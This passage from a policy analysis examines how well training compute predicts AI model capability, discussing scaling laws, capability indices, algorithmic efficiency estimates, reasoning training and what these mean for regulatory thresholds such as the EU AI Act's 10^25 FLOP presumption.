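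The evidence had not changed much by August 2026. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that results on predicting task performance are mixed and that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularities without removing them. It also cites a more encouraging 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same capabilities, even when they differ in size, design and method of splitting text. A company can meet the same-data condition when comparing its own models, but a regulator comparing models from several companies can't, because each company uses different data and most keep it secret.

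Predictions improve when a researcher averages over many tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen modelled results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, as a function of compute. Pimpale and colleagues report that he could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Much of this difference arises because errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average. If predictions for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 percentage points, and the errors are unrelated, the predicted average is off by only about 3 points. Real errors are partly related, since a developer with unusually good data will beat the prediction on many tasks at once, so averaging helps less than this. An official should therefore trust a predicted average more than a prediction that a model can or can't do one particular thing.

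### From many scores to one index

A plain average of benchmark scores works only if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, but developers and testers keep replacing benchmarks as models master them. A capability index avoids this problem by jointly estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used another S-curve:

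score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(K − d))

K is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program adjusts K, d and s until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can then be compared even if they share no tests, as long as results from other models link their tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

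Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. On their scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Because the formula contains neither compute nor release dates, it doesn't assume that models with more compute are more capable, so a regulator can use the index to check whether they are.

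The index assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but it is a fair approximation. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered results on eight benchmarks for 77 models and found that a single weighted combination of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three combinations together accounted for about 97%, with the second reflecting reasoning and the third programming.

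The remaining fifth can matter, because two models with the same index can differ on the skill an official is worried about. In work by Ho, Denain and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one of them did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

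An index also has measurement error, which is largest for models with few test results. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of AI prices, estimates one capability score for each model from many benchmarks and reports that the error is "far from uniform". To limit the effect of this error, it adjusts the least certain estimates towards the typical capability of models that came on the market in the same month. That is reasonable for a price index, but a regulator needs to know whether a little-tested model is exceptional, and this adjustment would make it look ordinary.

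### How well compute predicts the results

Researchers have tested the whole chain from compute to capability on real models, and the results depend heavily on which models they compare. Compute predicts capability very well within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way. Ruan and colleagues found that their main measure of capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute in each family they examined, with an R² above 0.9. However, most families contain only a few models, and a straight line can easily fit three to five points well.

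Compute predicted capability much less well across model families than within them. In one test, the researchers fitted curves to the 47 weaker models in their collection, which used no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP). They then predicted how 30 stronger models would perform on tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly. Predictions from other benchmark scores were accurate, but predictions from compute were far worse, probably because models from different families reached different levels of capability with the same compute. The researchers published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions from benchmark scores held up well. This helps someone who already has a few test results for a model, but not an official who knows only its compute.

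In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues measured the error of such forecasts. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted each forecasting method to the older models and used it to predict the results of newer ones. They scored the complete methods only on frontier models, defined as models that no model with less compute (or an earlier release date) had beaten. The errors below are in percentage points, with large misses counting for more than small ones.

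| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through an index of other benchmark results | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through users' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers | 19.7 | 9.5 |

A typical forecast from compute missed by 10 to 20 points, and forecasts from release date were often more accurate. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the release date reflects better methods for building models as well as growing compute. The differences between forecasting methods are noisy because there were so few frontier models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months.

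They also report R² values above 0.91 between compute and both intermediate measures of capability. The fit is this good partly because their frontier excludes every model beaten by one with less compute, so the remaining models can only stay level or improve as compute rises. A regulator also has to deal with the excluded models.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them openly available. Differences in training compute account for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all the models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Compute, release period and developer together account for 53% of the variation, leaving 47% to features of individual models, such as fine-tuning.

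Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is a different measure from the 32%, which is compute's share of the differences among all the models. For the frontier, they took the best model of each period, broke its score into the contributions in their formula, and calculated what share came from compute. That share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their last.

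Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, that predicts a rise of 2.9 in log-odds. The actual rise, from 30% to 85%, was 2.5. Compute explains most of this difference mainly because the gap in compute is so large. The same calculation would attribute little of the difference between two frontier models from the same year to compute. The compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates made by outsiders, but scaling remained the main driver of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models.

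Training compute explains much less of a model's capability below the frontier. The first model from a major developer to score at least 15% used about 10^23.1 FLOP. A later one scored slightly higher with about 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Compute alone would have predicted a lower score for the later model, but better methods more than made up for the reduction.

Extra compute seems to have changed the score least for the largest models. This result is less prominent but matters more for compute thresholds, because legal thresholds apply to those models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median amount of compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. A tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to 75% at the first slope, but only to 61% at the second. Both estimates are rough because each half has only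 61 models.

The link may also have weakened since these models came out. Erben and colleagues argue that pre-training compute has become a poorer guide to capability as developers make models reason for longer before answering, train them on other models' outputs, and update them frequently. The regressions can't show how far this has gone, because Pimpale and colleagues counted only pre-training compute and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included those models, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale. An official who applied the 0.79 slope to a reasoning model released in 2026 would be using a line fitted to a different kind of model.

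### Why a strong correlation can fail to separate two models

Correlation describes how closely compute and capability move together across a set of models. Discrimination is the ability to tell from their compute which of two models is more capable. The same data can show a strong correlation and poor discrimination, because the correlation depends on how widely the models' compute varies.

Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 powers of ten, or a factor of 4.3. This standard deviation is the residual spread, which measures how far models lie from the fitted line.

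Suppose a researcher studies models spread evenly over eight powers of ten of compute, roughly the range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had. With a residual spread of 0.63, compute would account for about 93% of the variation in capability. For models spread over a single power of ten, such as those between the European threshold and the American one, compute would account for only about 17%. The models scatter around the line equally in both cases, but in the narrower range the scatter is large compared with the differences in compute.

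Lourie and colleagues examined one set of experiments in which the models had similar losses, and lower loss seemed to have no effect on scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. In another set with a wider range of losses, a trend appeared.

Under the same assumptions, one can calculate the chance that the model with more training compute is the more capable of two. That chance is lower on MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, because the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

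| Ratio of training compute | Chance that the model with more compute does better on MMLU-Pro | Chance on MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 (10^25 against 9 × 10^24) | 52% | 51% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 87% | 79% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

Random guessing would rank two models correctly 50% of the time. Compute is therefore almost useless for ranking the developer's declared 9 × 10^24 model against one exactly at the European threshold. It is fairly informative when one model used ten times as much compute as the other, and close to decisive at a hundred times. These figures are favourable because they assume both models come from the same developer and period. Capability at a given level of compute varies more across developers and release years.

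If the developer of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model was as efficient as Meta and released it in early 2025, the formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted predicts an MMLU-Pro score of about 45%. With 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, the prediction would be 47%. But the residual spread means that about one model in five with the declared compute would score below 31% or above 61%. That 30-point range is much wider than the two-point difference between the predictions.

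Compute can still serve as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. In a market where models' training compute ranges from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a regulator can ignore most models with little risk of missing one of the most capable.

### Cyber and biological capabilities

The evidence so far covers general knowledge, mathematics and everyday reasoning. It suits the European presumption fairly well, because the presumption is about overall capability. But officials also worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and there is much less evidence on those.

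Pimpale and colleagues forecast cyber capabilities from models' release dates instead of their training compute, because developers no longer published compute figures for most frontier models. They tested 17 models on Cybench, a benchmark meant to represent real cybersecurity work, and estimated how users' ratings of models rise with release date and how Cybench scores rise with those ratings. In February 2025 they forecast that the best models would solve 55% of the tasks by January 2026 with a simple set of tools, and 66% with the best available set-up. Their best guess for a 90% success rate was December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029.

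That three-year range reflects a small number of models. It also leaves out the effect of the program around the model, which strongly affects results when the model works as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps on its own. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple program that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, and 62% with the best public one. The training compute was the same both times, so no formula based on compute alone could have predicted both results.

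Some evidence suggests that general capability carries over to practical work. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores to predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from the results of much weaker models. Programming scores contributed heavily to these predictions. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their index of general capability predicted the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured in human working time, with an R² of 0.85. An official who wants to predict practical performance from training compute also has to account for the error in predicting the general scores from compute.

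Specialisation makes that risky. The gap in efficiency between models was more than four times as large in mathematics as in general knowledge, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. A developer could also make a model especially good at finding flaws in software, either for commercial reasons or as a side effect of improving its programming skills. The model would then be more dangerous in that respect than one would predict from its compute or general index.

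Even this indirect evidence is missing for biological capabilities. None of these studies relates training compute to the ability to plan laboratory work or to help make a weapon, although Schaeffer and colleagues included the academic subjects of MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark. An official could argue that such help requires knowledge and reasoning, which improve with compute, but she couldn't attach a probability to the conclusion.

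Heim and Koessler point out that the size of the danger from a model depends not only on its abilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society can respond to an attack. Even a good prediction of a dangerous ability would therefore not be enough to estimate the danger.

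## Correcting for better methods and for differences between developers

A formula that predicts capability from training compute goes out of date because developers keep learning to get more capability from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a unit of training compute yields, given the methods and data used. An official who judges a 2026 model by a formula fitted to 2023 models has to correct for three years of growth in algorithmic efficiency. She also has to allow for differences between developers, since two companies training models in the same month may use methods of very different quality.

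### Effective compute

Researchers correct for time by converting a model's training compute into effective compute:

effective compute = C × g^t

A model's effective compute is C × g^t, where C is its training compute in FLOP, g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a chosen reference date. This is the compute that a developer using the methods of the reference date would have needed to build an equally capable model. If g is 3 and the reference date is a year ago, a new model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

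When two models used nearly the same compute, a few weeks' difference in age can matter as much as the difference in compute. Better methods make up for the gap between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 in about five weeks if g is 3, and in about three weeks if g is 6.

### Estimating the yearly gain

Nobody can observe g directly. To learn what the methods of 2012 could have achieved with the compute of 2023, someone would have had to use that much compute in 2012. Researchers therefore have to estimate g from the models that developers built.

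Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues included the publication year in their formula for loss, so they could calculate how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report the result as an efficiency gain of 2.83 times a year, or about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The claim that efficiency triples every year usually refers to this estimate. It covers only pre-training, and because models grew while methods improved, the formula may attribute some of the effect of extra compute to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the total gain by about a factor of ten, to roughly 2 times a year.

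Ho, Denain and colleagues used the scores from their capability index instead of loss. They assumed that

K = k × ln C + b

K is the model's index score and b represents the quality of its methods. The constant k is the rise in score when compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe, because b should be the same for every model in such a family. Three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168.

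They then subtracted k × ln C from each model's score to get b. Among the most capable models of each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise through compute alone would require e^(0.297 / 0.168) times as much compute, so g is about 6. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on the index, so a little over half of that gain would have happened without any growth in compute.

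Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies a g of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which implies a g of about 20. Allowing for statistical error within each family, g could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress in methods, to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate was higher, about 9, when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. Both estimates are meant to cover the whole industry but depend on slopes from twelve models made by one company.

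The highest estimates are of catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated this in December 2025 in *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The researcher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, the researcher selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to those models' compute and release dates.

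The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most gave a 57-fold annual fall, which the title rounds to 60. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Both extremes come from short records, five weeks for the slowest line and less than seven months for the fastest. The researcher forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

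One reader replied that a method with such scattered results can't be reliable and probably overstates progress. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Yet the reader predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 within a year, a 13-fold drop. The reader and the method's proponent disagreed much more about the method than about the rate of progress, and both thought a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up.

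The estimates differ partly because the figure of 3 comes from pre-training loss up to 2023, whereas benchmark scores also reflect everything developers do to a model after pre-training. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a company that follows knows the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs.

An official should therefore choose g according to what she wants to know. If she is worried about how little compute it now takes to reach a capability that alarmed regulators last year, she needs the catch-up figure. The estimates between 3 and 9 are suited to comparing a new frontier model with older ones.

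### Whether the gain depends on scale

Multiplying by g^t assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Ho, Denain and colleagues made this assumption because they had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it, and their results suggest it is wrong.

The gain from a new method can be written as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method used C operations, the new one needs C / f(C) to perform equally well. A single number, g, can describe the gain only if f(C) is the same at every scale.

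In their first experiments, the researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its recent improvements with older alternatives one at a time. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. An auditor who multiplies together the published savings from a developer's techniques would overestimate the total saving in the same way.

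They next trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, which small runs can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical large run in 2023, they estimate that moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer brought a 352-fold gain. A better division of compute between parameters and data added a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of only 2.6. These factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over a similar period may have been only 20-fold.

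The extrapolation is very long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. They didn't experiment with training data, which could account for some of the difference between their 3,360 and the earlier 22,000, and they included innovations only up to 2023. They measured the widening gap between the two designs directly, but the exact multipliers are less certain.

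The choice of reference method also matters when models are scaled up. Suppose a developer trains larger mixture-of-experts models each year without changing the design. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A regulator who publishes a value of g should therefore state the reference methods as well as the reference date.

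These findings seem to conflict with the catch-up estimates. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have gained least from better methods, while the catch-up data show small models improving extremely fast. The results probably differ because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch on ordinary text, whereas many small models released in 2025 could learn from the outputs of larger ones. The developers of these small models therefore benefited indirectly from gains that only a large training run could produce.

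### What a fixed threshold amounts to

The table shows how a fixed figure of 10^25 FLOP changes in meaning over three years.

| | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of a new 10^25 model after one year | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| After three years | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^28 |
| FLOP needed to match a 10^25 model from the reference date, after one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
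| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

European lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If g has been 3 since then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 is as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have been when they agreed. A developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 by using 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If g has been 6, 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough, which is less than half the compute at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

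The figure of 16 applies only to the lower half of the table, because it describes catching up. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer's new models improve 16-fold a year at constant compute. Errors also compound, so an official who uses 3 when the true value is 6 is off by a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three.

Regulators could avoid choosing g by asking developers for their models' loss, which reflects both compute and pre-training methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare their models by loss, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). An outside official would find the comparison difficult because companies' tokens and training data differ. Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief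 scientist, objected to the proposal mainly for that reason, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### Developers working at the same time

Correcting for a model's age applies the same yearly gain to every developer, but developers in the same period differ in efficiency. The 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models equals more than three years of progress if g is 3, and about two years if g is 6. Most of the error therefore remains after the correction for models released in the same year.

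An official who knows a particular company's history can make a somewhat better estimate. Suppose the company's last model performed as well as a typical model of the same age with three times the compute. She could then multiply the effective compute of its next model by 3, so 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP from a typical developer. This requires a reliable compute figure for the earlier model and assumes that the company's advantage has lasted.

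The most capable models may differ less in capability than their developers do in methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten best models on their index, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 points of one another. With k at 0.168, that gap corresponds to about a 3.3-fold difference in compute at equal efficiency. If two of these companies had used amounts of compute that differed tenfold, much of the difference would have to reflect unequal efficiency.

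Outsiders often suspect such cases but can seldom prove them. The reader who criticised the catch-up estimates described Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 as models widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, and thought they had inflated the result. When the researcher recalculated without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, so the reader withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result. The recalculation didn't settle whether their methods were inefficient.

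### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees safety as the company scales up its models, said that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate the compute it uses to train Claude. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some were trained with much less.

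McCandlish concluded from this that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less accurately than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He added that progress may speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He said compute remains essential to AI development, but regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

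McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models if regulators used it alone, and said that reliance on it had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs, although it can't see their figures. He accepted that giving competitors this information would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat, but thought the matter had become too important to keep quiet about.

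Kaplan gave the same figure on the same day and added that many of the models had used far less than 10^26. Both men speak for Anthropic, so Kaplan's statement doesn't independently confirm McCandlish's. Neither gave a total for any model or explained which operations Anthropic had counted, and no outsider has checked the claim.

Those omissions matter because the European Commission leaves the compute used to train an already finished teacher model out of its student's total, so a model can stay below 10^26 FLOP after learning from a much larger one. McCandlish didn't say whether any Claude model had such a teacher. "Most" also refers to the number of models, so Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models count as much as its largest, which may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

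The claim is still plausible, because outsiders can easily overestimate a run's compute if they know only how many chips the company has. A developer running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the final run used only a third of those chips, or all of them for a month, the total would be close to 10^26.

Spending is an even poorer guide to the size of a training run. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work* (2026), estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, less than 1% of that. A company with such a budget could easily afford a much larger run, so its budget isn't evidence that it chose a smaller one.

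Anthropic benefits from appearing efficient, but it also named a threshold that it expects to bring more of its own models under regulation. An official can reasonably take the disclosure as a reason to doubt outside estimates of Claude's compute, though it doesn't establish how much compute any one model used.

Researchers who estimate g rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute for many proprietary models. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent frontier models more than that of older ones, the researchers have underestimated g, because they have attributed improvements to extra compute that came from better methods. The catch-up analysis left out models whose compute was too uncertain.

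### Small models that overtake large ones

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones because developers have improved their data, designs and post-training methods. The relationship between compute and risk is therefore uncertain and keeps changing, so a threshold that legislators set today may miss dangerous models in the future.

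In the catch-up analysis, Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scored below 30 on the Artificial Analysis index. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. European law's presumption of high-impact capabilities applies only to Llama, the weaker model. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to reason probably contributed to the difference in scores, but an official who looked only at total compute would still rank the two models in the wrong order.

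Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability with a compute threshold. They recommend instead using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, which regulators would then examine more closely. A small model overtaking a large one from two years earlier doesn't undermine this approach, provided that the newest leading models still use the most compute.

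The two purposes require regulators to move the threshold in opposite directions. If g is 3, regulators would have had to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026 to keep it at the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. To keep pace with the largest runs at that rate, regulators would have had to raise the threshold to about 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP over the same three years, nearly 2,000 times the lower figure. The European presumption fits the second purpose better, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

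*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) supports the idea that the largest developers will stay ahead. More efficient methods let developers with little compute reach capabilities they couldn't reach before, but developers with a lot of compute can use the same methods and go further. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new and possibly dangerous capabilities first, and others follow later. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this argument by showing that some methods bring larger gains at larger scales.

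This counterpoint is only a partial answer to Hooker. It helps a regulator who wants to examine a new capability when it first appears, but not one who wants to stop it from spreading, because smaller developers will eventually reach it with compute far below any threshold set for the leaders. It also depends on the leading developers using roughly the same methods. A developer that has kept a large improvement secret can reach the frontier with a much smaller training run than its competitors need.

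Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, also expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. It says regulators could handle better pre-training methods by updating their thresholds periodically, if nothing else about training were changing. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that even then they would need a wide margin. A threshold of 6.9 × 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier. To include a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency, based on the spread that Mertens and colleagues found, a regulator would have to divide that threshold by about 6.4, to 1.1 × 10^26. The Claude models missed by the first threshold would still have been below this one.

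## Accounting for capability gained outside the main training run

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to the article that Epoch AI wrote with the DeepMind newsletter. An official who knew the size of the pre-training run therefore knew nearly all of the training compute. The article gives three reasons why this has changed. Compute used for reasoning training can add far more capability than the same amount used for pre-training. Developers also use a lot of compute on other models that help train the one they release, and regulators leave much of it out of the total. Finally, a finished model can do more when it has tools and more compute for each answer.

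### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reasoning training, a developer applies reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its working before each answer, and the training reinforces working that led to correct answers. After thousands of rounds, the model produces longer and better working, so it uses more compute per answer when people use it.

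The gains can be very large. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. In 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1-high. GPT-4o scores 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1-high scores 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

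Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by spending that compute on more pre-training. Mertens and colleagues found a slope for MMLU-Pro of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, which supports this, because 10% more compute would raise a score of 48% by less than one percentage point.

The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek one, because outsiders can only guess whether OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and how much compute it added. The comparison also combines two effects, since o1-high had extra training and used a large amount of compute for each answer.

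Other kinds of post-training add much less. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, an openly documented model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on pairs of better and worse answers. That stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's total compute, and raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. This is a large gain for so little compute, but too small to put the model in a different class.

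### How much compute goes into reasoning training

Before September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). DeepSeek's R1, which used about 20% of its compute for post-training, was an early sign of change. Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that by mid-2025 xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. These figures all date from 2025 or earlier, so post-training's share of compute in today's leading models may be quite different.

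Reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast once it made up a large share of the total compute budget. If a developer starts with reasoning training at 1% of pre-training and multiplies it by ten every four months, the two are equal after eight months. Tripling reasoning training then doubles the total budget, and tripling it again multiplies the budget by 2.5. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end within little more than a year.

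If reasoning training grew as large as pre-training, total training compute would become a somewhat better guide to capability. Reasoning training distorts the compute count most when it brings a large gain for little compute, and a stage as large as pre-training uses a lot. The gain per operation may also fall. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4 without much visible improvement, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be very inefficient at that scale. He calls this evidence inconclusive, and it comes from one company that may have done the training badly.

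### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a leading model that departed from the usual growth in training compute. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search.

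According to Epoch AI, new reasoning methods in post-training let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older kinds of post-training could instead spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning methods. If cost is proportional to the number of operations, total training compute falls about ninefold. Epoch AI based the factor of ten on limited data and warns that it varies by benchmark.

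Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself should have produced an even better model, but OpenAI chose not to. Epoch AI thinks the company ran short of time. Reasoning training requires many experiments and a large supply of suitable problems, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

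On this account, the drop in compute was temporary and caused by commercial pressure, and Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Anthropic later stated that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that at least one leading developer has continued to produce highly capable models with relatively small runs.

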